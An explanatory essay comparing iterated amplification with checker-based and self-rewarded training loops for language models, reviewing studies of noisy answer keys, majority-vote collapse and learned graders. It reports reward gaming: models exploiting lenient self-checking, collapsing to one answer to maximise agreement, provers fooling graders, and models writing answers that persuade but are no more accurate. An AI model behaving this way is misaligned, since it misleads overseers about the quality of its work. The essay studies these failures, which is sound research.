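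Finally, suppose somebody computed the key with the faulty rule. The key then accepts 8 and rejects 3, and the checker-based loop ends up with the same wrong function as iterated amplification, so an external objective isn't necessarily correct. But developers can test a key without training anything, by applying σ five times by hand and comparing the results. They could test X the same way here, since a permutation is easy to follow. For a transit system, they have no such calculation to compare X's answers with.

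### What wrong keys do to language models

For a question whose key is wrong, J is negative, because the checker never accepts the right answer and always accepts one wrong answer. Training on that question alone should teach the mistake. Across thousands of questions, the effect depends on whether the mistakes have anything in common. The faulty permutation key follows a rule that a model can learn and apply to new permutations, but most wrong answers in a real key don't share a rule.

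Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They usually trained on 2,048 problems, and for a chosen share of these they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong one. Models from the Qwen family still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same speed however many answers were wrong, so it fitted the false answers about as easily as the true ones. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama was memorizing answers instead of learning how to find them.

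Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more pessimistic. They rechecked a training set that earlier researchers had treated as 100% wrong, and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It did 8–10% worse than with correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The replacement answers in the study by Rahman and colleagues also came from the model being trained, so some of those may have been right too, and the 70% figure may overstate how well Qwen did.

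The model in Zhu and Kang's experiment earned far more reward from wrong answer keys than from correct ones. A model of the same kind had produced the wrong answers, so the first model already tended to give them. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A high training reward meant only that the model agreed with the key, just as X's high scores under the faulty rule mean only that X agrees with H.

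A verifier can also have a consistent bias without being wrong about any particular question. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this case for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The model generates new data points, a verifier accepts those close enough to its expected values, and the model is refitted to the accepted points. Yi and colleagues prove that the model ends up at the centre of the verifier's expectations, called its "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up.

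Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1. A model that starts at 2.6 improves until it reaches 2.1 and then stops, but one that starts at 2.03 gets worse because the filter pulls it toward 2.1. The proof covers only a simple statistical model, although Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with an image generator and a small language model. The end point of this kind of loop depends on the verifier and can be worked out before training starts. In iterated amplification, the end point depends on how H's answers fit together, and there may be several end points when subquestions can lead back to the original question.

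### Random errors and repeated errors

Even if H's rules are right, X's mistakes carry over to higher levels. If X starts with 99% accuracy, mistakes are independent, and each answer needs two correct subanswers, then an answer five levels up depends on 32 answers from the bottom, and its accuracy is 0.99³², or about 72%.

This assumes that X copies its targets perfectly. If copying makes another 1% of answers wrong at each level, accuracy after five levels is about 53%. With an answer key at every level, mistaken targets never reach X, so the only errors left are copying errors, which don't accumulate.

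| Levels above the start | No key, perfect copying | No key, 1% copying errors | Answer key, 1% copying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 85% | 73% | 99% |
| 5 | 73% | 53% | 99% |

The figures without a key are probably too pessimistic, because training can smooth out random errors. In the 2018 experiments, X kept getting new permutations, so it had to learn a general method instead of remembering answers. If 73% of the targets are right and the rest are scattered over dozens of other numbers, the correct method still fits the data best. X can then become more accurate than the answers it learned from, but this isn't guaranteed, and in those experiments X stayed less accurate than the system it was imitating.

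Smoothing doesn't remove an error that follows a pattern. Every copy of X that learned from the faulty H gives σ⁴(1) when asked for σ⁵(1), so taking a majority vote or training for longer only makes X give that wrong answer more consistently. Checker-based loops have the same weakness when the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. But in iterated amplification, the pattern can come from X as well as from H. If X consistently underestimates construction costs and H can't tell, the error affects every comparison that depends on cost, and X then learns from those comparisons.

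### Somebody wins the game

Charlie Steiner made much the same point in a comment on Paul Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post. He argued that tree search works as amplification because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the program's move probabilities tied to reality. He thought that training a model to predict a human who consults that same model was only a search for self-confirming answers, with no guarantee that any existed or were any good.

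Steiner later withdrew part of this. He had not realised that the tree in iterated amplification was made of subquestions, and he said that this made the analogy with AlphaGo Zero a lot tighter. A tree of subquestions can end in facts, as in permutation powering. But Christiano agreed that there was a real sense in which AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable, which was part of his reason for running the 2018 experiments.

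Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether the model in iterated amplification is also grounded, since at some point a human has to answer without consulting it. Steiner agreed that this was true of the data the model learns from, but said that a game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random. In iterated amplification, a tree of badly chosen subquestions also ends in an answer, but nothing in the process determines whether that answer is correct.

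AlexMennen describes how game results correct the mistakes of AlphaGo Zero's network. If the network wrongly rates a bad position as good, the search steers games towards that position, which makes the program play worse at first. The results of those games then lower the network's rating of the position.

On this account, search makes the program both more capable and better aligned, where "aligned" means trying to win rather than to reach some other kind of position. Training the network to imitate the search loses a little capability and alignment because the imitation is imperfect. The loop works because each search gains more than the imitation loses. AlexMennen thinks iterated amplification should aim for the same balance. Distillation will probably always do some damage to alignment, so the next round of amplification needs to repair it.

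In iterated amplification, the human overseer, H, would have to correct the errors. This seems reasonable for many errors. If X gives a careless answer about borrowing costs, H can ask for the interest rate separately and notice that the two answers are inconsistent. But H can correct only errors that H would recognise. When H's own rule omits the final σ, each round of amplification puts the error back.

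Still, an external objective isn't always an advantage. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* starts from the difficulty of finding a reward function that matches what people care about. Christiano writes that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might. Ofer, another commenter, explains that the search maximizes whatever function it is given, so a strong enough search will exploit any flaw in that function. The rules of Go have no such flaw, because a Go program's only purpose is to win. Christiano deliberately left the external objective out of iterated amplification, for tasks where any objective someone could write down would be wrong. But without one, nothing outside the loop can correct the overseer.

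### Three objections

People write the answer key, choose the problems and decide what the tests should cover, so the training signal in a checker-based loop also comes from human judgment. Its difference from iterated amplification may therefore look like one of degree.

The two loops differ in what the human-made part takes as input. A checker with an answer key compares an answer with a stored one, in the same way for every model, while H's program in the 2018 experiments worked from X's answers to the subquestions. Timing doesn't separate them, because that program, like a checker, was finished before training started. The choice of problems affects what a model practises, but it doesn't change which answer to a given problem is right. The human judgment in a key can still be poor. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of the 600 examples (62%) they checked from a widely used dataset of database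 queries, and training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

In the 2018 experiments, whenever H asked a primitive question, such as what σ(x) is, the system returned the correct answer. This could mean that iterated amplification had an external objective after all, at the bottom of the tree instead of the top.

The looked-up facts about single steps rule out all but one of the 40,320 permutations of the numbers 1 to 8. If X had to answer the single-step questions as well, it could pick any permutation τ and answer every question about σ as if it were about τ, and H's correct rules would not expose the error. But looking up single steps does not check an answer about five steps. The loop with the missing σ received only true facts and still got most powers wrong.

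The objection does show that the experiments were easier than the real proposal. H's program and the looked-up facts contained everything needed to compute an answer key. X's success shows that when the overseer's rules imply the right answers, the loop can reach them without being given them. An overseer who weighs disruption in one district against shorter journeys in another has no rules that imply the right answer.

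In iterated amplification, the overseer H can use a checker as a tool, such as by running a test suite, adding up a budget in a spreadsheet or checking a lemma with a proof assistant. The two loops would then seem to become the same.

The two loops merge on any question the checker can settle as a whole. If H only passes on Lean's verdict on a complete proof, the loop is expert iteration. More often, the checker covers only some of the parts. Suppose a comparison of two transit designs needs ten subanswers, each right 99% of the time. All ten will be right about 90% of the time. If a checker guarantees seven of them, that rises to about 97%. This gain is a good reason to give overseers such tools. But H still decides how much each subanswer should count, which the checker can't verify. It therefore makes sense to classify a mixed system question by question instead of giving the whole system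 one label.

### How to classify a loop

Four questions are usually enough to place a training loop:

1. Does anything score complete answers, or only parts of them?
2. Would the same answer get the same score if the model's other answers were different?
3. Could another way of splitting the question change which answer counts as good, or only how soon the loop finds it?
4. Which features of an answer have no effect on its score?

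The second question distinguishes the two loops. The loop has an external objective if the score would stay the same, and it is a form of iterated amplification if the only standard is what an overseer concludes from the model's other answers. The fourth question shows where an external objective may still be inadequate.

| Loop | What judges the complete answer | Does this depend on the model's other answers? | What splitting affects | What goes unjudged |
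|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Answer key | No | Nothing, as there is no splitting | The rationale |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | No | Nothing, as search looks ahead instead | How the player won |
| Prover that splits theorems into lemmas | Lean | No | How soon it finds a proof | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Permutation powering in 2018 | H's rules | Yes | Which answer X learns | Whether the rules are right |
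| Summaries of whole books | People reading the model's lower-level summaries | Yes | What the final summary can contain | Whatever the lower-level summaries left out |
| Comparing transit designs | A human weighing X's subanswers | Yes | Which design counts as better | Whether the weights are right |

The second question is harder to answer when the judge is itself a trained model, and hardest when a model judges its own answers.

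## Loops with no checker or with a learned one

A model can also train on its own answers without an answer key or an overseer who reads its output. The simplest substitute for a checker is a vote, in which the model answers a question many times and developers treat its most common answer as correct.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues had a language model write several rationales for each question, kept the ones that ended in the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. This is STaR's filter with a vote in place of the answer key. It can help because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer will win almost every large vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, that answer will win instead.

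Early work of this kind usually ran the loop for only one or a few rounds, so it didn't show what would happen over many more.

### Self-Rewarded Training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. In its method, Self-Rewarded Training, the current model makes 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one among the 32, and 0 otherwise. After one training step, the updated model attempts new problems, and its own most common answers determine the new rewards. This takes no more compute than RLVR, which also needs many attempts per problem.

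In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on recent competition problems that were not among them.

| Training problems | Number | Compared with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About the same peak accuracy |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | About the same peak accuracy |
| DAPO, mostly from a competition-training website | 17,398 | About 75% of the final accuracy at its peak, then a collapse |

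The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever training set it used. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving accuracy. Accuracy also fell on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. Training had reached the kind of fixed point that cousin_it described in an objection to iterated amplification, using a hypothetical model that answered "seven" to everything.

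If all 32 attempts end in 1, then 1 wins the vote and every attempt earns the maximum reward. Equal rewards make every advantage zero, so training does not move the model away from that answer. Any model that answers each question consistently is therefore a fixed point of this loop, whether its answers are right or wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to determine when to stop. This reintroduces an answer key, but only to monitor training.

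Another remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model beforehand and train against those stored answers. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with live votes. By the classifying questions above, this is a different kind of loop, because an answer's score no longer depends on the current model's other answers. The stored votes are an external answer key, but the key contains many mistakes and can't improve as the model does.

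Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, choosing problems either by the original model's accuracy or, without needing true answers, by how strongly its attempts agreed. The model didn't collapse in three passes and did about as well as one trained on true answers for the whole set. But its attempts soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left little to learn from. They suspect this protected it, and expect longer training could still cause a collapse.

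### Amplifying whichever answer leads

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the vote does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training fully optimized the reward from one vote while keeping the model close to its previous version, the new probability would be

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

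where w is greater than 1 and grows as developers let the model change more. With w = 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, 86% and then 95%. The checker in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, also tripled the odds each round, but it tripled the odds of the right answer. A vote triples the odds of whichever answer was ahead at the start.

A real training step makes only part of that change. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability still approaches 1 if the same answer stays in the lead and each step raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

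He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward based on the model's confidence. Training changed whether the model's answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, it only made the model more confident in its existing answer.

They then compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including votes and several measures of confidence. All of them helped at first and hurt later, though in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty at each word led the model to repeat itself. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

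Small training sets were an exception. Over 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a single year's AIME. They attribute it to the model quickly settling on an answer to each of a few problems, after which the training signal disappears. With a constant supply of new problems, the model keeps being rewarded for agreement, and the easiest way to agree is to give every problem the same answer.

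How long a model can train on majority voting before it collapses depends on what it learned beforehand. In a comparison of seven models, He and colleagues found that the ones that lasted longest also gained most from training on true answers. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models, which had seen less mathematics than Qwen, failed to generalize from self-derived rewards. They quickly reached high training rewards, but their rationales didn't support their answers. One did generalize after further pre-training on mathematics and fine-tuning on explicit reasoning.

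*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another remedy, which compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, performance declined sharply with ordinary voting but stayed stable with this method. But a model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to every rephrased question, so the bad fixed point remains, even if training is less likely to reach it.

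### Why wrong votes can still teach

When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every vote was wrong, it still improved on other competition problems. Such early gains are puzzling if a vote only strengthens the leading answer, because problems with a wrong leading answer should then stay wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems. All the problems in a batch contribute to one update of the same parameters. In their experiments, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage on its own, and what matters is whether many wrong votes push in the same direction. They write the update from majority voting as

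G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E,

where G_true is the update from true answers, β is the share of it that voting fails to deliver, and E is the part that points elsewhere. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred. In a large batch, E is therefore small compared with G_true if the mistakes are unrelated.

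If each verdict on an attempt is reversed at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) G_true. The factor 1 − 2ε equals Gupta and Joshi's J when both error rates are ε. With 30% of verdicts reversed, the expected update keeps the right direction but has 40% of its full size.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same attempts. They estimated the cosine of the angle between each update and the true one for a very large batch. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

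| Reward | Attempts misjudged | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1, within error |
| True verdicts reversed at random | 20.4% | 1, within error |
| True verdicts reversed for long correct and short incorrect attempts | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more reversals | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A general-purpose learned reward model | Doesn't apply, as its scores are continuous | 0.98 |

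This is the earlier distinction between random and repeated errors, measured in language models. That distinction also explains how a model can correct a wrong vote. Among the hardest problems in a test set, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, the majority answer was correct for 13 of the 66, about three times as many as new samples from an unchanged model would have corrected.

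Training on true answers still produced much higher accuracy. On the full test set, accuracy measured by a vote of 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority-vote answers and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Over the nine steps they tracked, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their training runs were much too short to reach the collapse that He and colleagues describe, so the two results are compatible.

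They expect voting to fail where mistakes are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate. The second prediction doesn't fit well with the small training sets on which training didn't collapse. Results on stored votes also differ. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but delivered far less of the true update, whereas in the 2025 experiments stored votes worked about as well as current ones. Stored votes may be safer over a long run but less effective at each step.

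### A language model in the human's place

When Huang and colleagues published their 2022 results, some readers saw a connection with iterated amplification. A pre-trained language model has learned to predict what people write, so to some extent it simulates a person. Asking it to reason before it answers gives the simulated person time to think, and training the model on its conclusions is then distillation. On this view, the loop amplifies a human's judgment even though no human takes part.

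Supporters added that people also improve through practice without a teacher, and that developers can read the text a model produces before training on it to see roughly how the next round will change the model. Others compared the method to a child learning arithmetic by practising whatever felt right, which might strengthen bad habits along with good ones. Supporters accepted that a learner needs some competence before its own judgment is useful. Without it, a learner can grow increasingly sure of a mistaken theory, as a physics crank does.

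A loop can use a model in place of a person and still count as iterated amplification, since H′ also stands in for H in the 2018 algorithm. But H′ keeps receiving records of H's decisions, while a language model trained on majority votes receives no new human decisions. After the first round, it is partly imitating its own earlier output, and with each round there is less reason to expect it to resemble the people whose writing it first learned from.

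Shafayat and colleagues measured this drift as the distance between the model's outputs and the original model's, which rose sharply when accuracy collapsed. A model that answers 1 to every problem has lost whatever resemblance to human judgment the original model had. The vote gave those answers the maximum score, though a person reading them would have noticed the problem at once.

The vote also replaces very little of what an overseer does, because it only counts identical answers to one question. A loop would be closer to iterated amplification if it kept a fixed copy of the original model in H's role and let that copy send subquestions to the newest model. The simulated person would then stay the same while the model helping them improved. The result would depend on how well the copy reproduces a person's judgment in a task that probably appears rarely in its training text. It would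 also inherit the misconceptions people share, which are the errors that don't cancel out.

### Graders that learn from human scores

Voting requires answers short enough to compare. Two correct proofs in ordinary language may share hardly a sentence, and no program can check them unless someone translates them into Lean. Developers can instead train a model to grade proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from DeepSeek, uses a learned grader. DeepSeek trained the grader on proofs that people had scored, then used its verdicts as rewards for a model that writes proofs. The human scores set the standard for a good proof, and the grader applies that standard to each new proof without further human input.

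He et al. list DeepSeekMath-V2 alongside AlphaProof as a system with external rewards, which they expect to keep working as models improve. They note that a compiler doesn't become a weaker verifier when programs get more sophisticated, but a learned grader can become weaker as the prover improves. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones, so that J, the difference between these rates, is 0.85. As the prover's remaining mistakes become subtler, the grader may start accepting 60% of flawed proofs, which would lower J to 0.35 even though the grader hasn't changed. If the prover finds a kind of flawed proof that the grader accepts more often than sound ones, J becomes negative and training makes the proofs worse.

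The learned reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested shows a mild form of this. Its update was only about 11 degrees from the true one, but its biases recurred from problem to problem, so a larger batch wouldn't remove the error. It was a general-purpose model, and a specialist proof grader might do better.

He and colleagues tried the simplest kind of learned judge, in which one model both solves problems and checks its own solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, whose solutions are hard to find but can be checked with arithmetic. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit its own leniency. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%.

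This was much better than rewarding confidence, but verdicts that are right somewhat more than half the time are far less reliable than a compiler, and checking a sum is much easier than checking a proof. The judge is the model in training, so it changes with every update. Its judgment can improve, but it can also become more likely to accept bad answers.

To keep a separate grader useful, developers need new scores for the harder proofs that a better prover writes. Where those scores come from decides whether the loop amplifies human judgment:

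- People can score the new proofs unaided. This is ordinary human supervision, and it ends when the proofs become too hard for them.
- People can score them with the grader's help, for instance by checking the specific errors it claims to have found. This is amplification in the 2018 sense, since the model's help lets a person judge something they could not have judged alone. If the grader then learns from those scores, its help should improve in the next round.
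- The grader can score each proof many times and keep its most common verdict. This is majority voting again, applied to grades, and a flaw that the grader consistently misses will win every vote.

The same system could move from one of these categories to another during training without any visible change in its design. To classify it, someone would need to know who produced the latest scores and what help they had.

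### Deep Cogito's claim

Deep Cogito says that it trains commercial-scale language models by iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on existing Llama and Qwen models. The company says that in each round it creates "higher intelligence capabilities via subroutines that usually involve more computation", then trains the model to reproduce the results directly. It calls this an alignment strategy that is not limited by an overseer's intelligence.

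The company explains amplification in a footnote by comparing its subroutines to reasoning before answering, verifying answers and sampling several responses. It says in another footnote that it uses the method in all domains, not only checkable ones such as mathematics and programming.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with four models of 70 to 671 billion parameters. It puts more weight on distillation, to give models a better "intuition" for where their reasoning should go. The largest model receives a training signal on its reasoning as well as its final answer, partly to discourage it from wandering. According to the company, this model's reasoning is 60% shorter than that of a comparable DeepSeek model, and all eight models together cost less than $3.5 million to train.

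Deep Cogito's method fits the formula Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ)), but so do STaR and AlphaGo Zero. The company does not explain how it determines that an amplified answer is better. For a programming problem, "answer verification" could mean running tests, in which case the loop is verifier-filtered self-training. For advice on a transit system, it could mean a vote, a learned grader or a person's judgment, and these would produce very different loops. The company lists "human data generation" among its costs but does not describe what the people did. Neither the amplification step nor the distillation step includes an overseer who splits questions or combines answers.

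In the July announcement's comparison with AlphaGo, Deep Cogito describes how the network learns from the search but also leaves something out, which is that the network learns from who won the game as well. The company names no equivalent of that external objective for domains without a checker.

Deep Cogito's evidence is mainly benchmark scores, on which its models often beat others of the same size. These scores support the claim that the models are good, but they can't show how much the loop contributed, because Deep Cogito doesn't compare its models with versions trained on the same data without the loop. Scores on tests with known answers also don't show what the method does where nobody knows the answer.

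The table below sorts the loops by who or what judges the outputs.

| Loop | What decides that an output is good | Does that judgment improve with the model? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by the current model | Its most common answer | At first, but it can later collapse | Neither |
| Stored votes from the original model | The original model's most common answers | No | Verifier-filtered self-training with a flawed key |
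| A model that checks its own solutions | The same model, given an easier task | It can improve or get worse | Neither |
| A fixed grader trained on human scores | A model that imitates past human scores | No, and it may weaken as proofs get subtler | Verifier-filtered self-training with a learned verifier |
| A grader retrained on scores from people it assists | People with the model's help | Yes, if the help makes their scores more accurate | Iterated amplification, applied to grading |
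| Deep Cogito's models | Undisclosed | The company implies that it does | Undetermined |

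## Whether these loops vindicate or test iterated amplification

Deep Cogito's comparison of its training with AlphaGo is one of several attempts to connect iterated amplification with loops that have a checker. Christiano made the connection in 2017, and others returned to it once reasoning models appeared. None of them goes as far as claiming that reasoning models have proved iterated amplification right.

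### What Christiano, Ord and *AI 2027* claim

In a post of 19 October 2017, Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a "proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". He argued that if someone finds a way to make a model more capable while preserving its alignment, the loop that trained AlphaGo Zero can repeat that improvement until the model is very powerful. AlphaGo Zero showed that the repetition works, but a way to improve a model while preserving its alignment was still missing. Christiano presented the search for one as a research problem that people could already work on. In another 2017 article, he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

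Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, is more interested in how fast AI might improve. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he treats the methods as a single idea, which powered AlphaGo Zero and which was also discovered independently by Anthony and colleagues and by Christiano, who proposed it as a safety strategy. Ord describes how a company could apply it to language models by letting a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, training a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeating the process. He thinks this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own abilities, and he sees a problem for governments because it could happen inside a company without outsiders knowing.

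Ord also doubts that the loop will work. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he gave the literal version for reasoning models less than a 50% chance, and "maybe" 10%, though he thought something similar had a substantial chance. His main worry is that the loop might stall. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in rounds of 25,000, or about 1,160 rounds, before its network could learn nothing more from the search. On another task, the loop might stall in the first round. Ord also suspects that the loop might help only where success is clear. For example, a company that wants to write persuasive emails to a regulator can't send 10,000 of them to find out which ones work.

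As of July 2026, Ord was still sceptical about an intelligence explosion. He told podcast host Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set one off, though he considered the possibility credible enough to prepare for. He also said that AI systems can try to prove a given mathematical statement, but that it isn't clear they can work out which statements are interesting. A proof assistant doesn't help with that choice, because it certifies trivial theorems as readily as important ones.

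*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which makes a breakthrough with iterated distillation and amplification in March 2027. The scenario defines amplification broadly, to include longer thinking, running many copies in parallel, and intensively evaluating the results to keep the best. In the story, early versions had already worked for years on mathematics and programming because amplification techniques "often rely on access to some ground truth signal of accuracy". The models then become good enough at judging more subjective work that the loop can improve them at many other tasks. The explanation of the early successes fits the evidence on checker-based training, but the later success is a forecast that assumes a model's judgment can replace the checker.

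Oscar Davies criticized that forecast in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, objecting that the scenario links to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which covers only five small algorithmic tasks and no subjective work. He is right that those experiments can't support the forecast. But by his own account, the link is in a sentence about earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement, so the scenario doesn't cite the paper as proof of the forecast. The paper is a weak example even of minor successes, since that sentence is about general intelligence and the experiments involved puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network.

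### From a working loop to a vindicated proposal

Christiano, Ord and *AI 2027* all stop short of claiming that the success of checker-based training vindicates the 2018 proposal. But their comparisons suggest an argument that goes like this:

1. AlphaGo Zero and verifier-filtered self-training amplify a model's abilities and distill the results.
2. They have raised models' abilities over many rounds.
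3. Iterated amplification predicted that such loops would do this.
4. Therefore, iterated amplification is vindicated.

The first premise is true in the loose sense given by the formula Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ)). The second is well supported for Go but less so for language models. Models trained with ReST-EM got worse at programming in the second round, and Yue and colleagues' results suggest that RLVR may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. If so, each round gives the next one little to build on. But the models they tested were small by current standards, so the question remains open for the largest systems.

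The third premise needs more care. AlphaGo Zero was already complete when Christiano wrote his post, so it was an example he could cite rather than a successful prediction. The proposal did come before the language-model results, but anyone who believed in expert iteration, which uses an external objective, had as much reason to predict their success. The results therefore support only what the two ideas have in common.

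The conclusion also uses "iterated amplification" in a different sense from the third premise. Ord and *AI 2027* use the term for any loop that repeatedly amplifies and distills, and in that sense AlphaGo Zero is an example of it. The 2018 proposal is more specific and depends on at least five claims:

- Tracking: a model can keep learning from a target that changes as the model improves.
- Stability: the loop stays on course without an external objective.
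- Coordination: on tasks that nobody can check, a human with several copies of the model does better than one copy.
- Alignment: if the model starts out aligned, it remains aligned through each round.
- Cost: the method can compete with other ways of training.

All five have to hold for the proposal to do what its supporters hope, so strong evidence for one of them may barely change the overall outlook. Suppose someone initially gives the tracking claim a 60% chance and each of the others 50%, and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.6 × 0.5⁴, or about 3.8%. Now suppose a checker-based loop succeeds, and that this was 95% likely if the tracking claim is true and 10% likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the tracking claim rises to

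(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 93%.

If the success was equally likely whether or not the other claims are true, each of them stays at 50%, and the chance that all five hold rises only to about 5.8%. These numbers are invented and the claims aren't independent, but the calculation shows why someone can be impressed by AlphaGo Zero and still doubt the proposal.

### Keeping up with a moving target

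Checker-based loops are most relevant to the tracking claim, which was far from obvious in 2017. A network that copies a steadily improving teacher might fall further behind each round, forget what it had learned earlier, or swing back and forth as its own mistakes changed the next targets. AlphaGo Zero's network avoided these problems, even though its move targets came from a search that used the network itself.

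If a network couldn't learn to imitate its own amplified version even when the rules of Go corrected its value estimates, there would have been little reason to expect iterated amplification to work with human judgment alone. The Go result removed that objection, which could have been fatal. But Go was an easier case than the one the proposal was designed for, so success there is weaker evidence for the proposal than failure would have been against it.

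Language models support this claim less than their progress suggests. The answer key is fixed, and STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model in every round, so no single network has to keep up with changes in its accepted solutions. The board games are better evidence, and so are the 2018 experiments, in which X's targets did change.

Even AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't keep absorbing the gains from search indefinitely. When training stalled, the full program was still more than 2,000 Elo points stronger than the network without search. Ord suggests that each new language model might need many more parameters to absorb what its amplified predecessor could do. In that case, the loop could continue only as long as developers could afford bigger models.

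### Staying on course without a score

A loop with a checker can't show that loops are stable without one. A more useful comparison removes the checker but keeps the training method the same. Shafayat and colleagues came close to this by using majority votes instead, and the collapse they saw on their largest set of problems suggests that the answer key keeps the loop stable.

It doesn't follow that iterated amplification would collapse too, and the 2018 experiments are evidence that it wouldn't. Christiano and colleagues concluded from them that the loop can be stable and efficient even though its training signal keeps changing and no external objective guides it. That conclusion is fair for the five tasks they tested, where the overseer was a program with correct rules.

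A real overseer would be far more discerning than a vote but less reliable than those programs. Checker-based training doesn't show how good the overseer has to be, because the checker corrects mistakes that the overseer would otherwise have to catch.

### Better answers where nobody can check

Supporters of the coordination claim might extrapolate that if longer thinking and more copies help with mathematics, they may well help with transit planning. In Ord's example of how more copies could help, a manager sends a project to ten employees instead of one, and an eleventh reads the ten reports and selects the best.

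How much this helps depends on the eleventh employee. Suppose each report has a 20% chance of being sound. If the reader can recognise a sound report with certainty, the chance of ending up with one is about 89%, and with a hundred employees it is practically 100%. Now suppose the reader approves 80% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones, then picks at random from those approved. Among the approved reports, the sound share is

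(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3.

The chance of choosing a sound report is therefore about 33%. Hiring more employees doesn't raise it, because the extra reports that pass include unsound ones as well as sound ones. The reader is close to the first case with software tests but in the second case at best with a transit proposal, for which nobody knows the approval rates.

The models may also make the reader's job harder. In the July 2026 interview, Ord complained that they produce answers the user will find convincing. He thought they were getting better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, so their answers might be getting harder to fault without getting more accurate. If the reader in the example came to approve 70% of the unsound reports, the chance of choosing a sound one would fall to about 22%, barely better than taking the first report on the pile.

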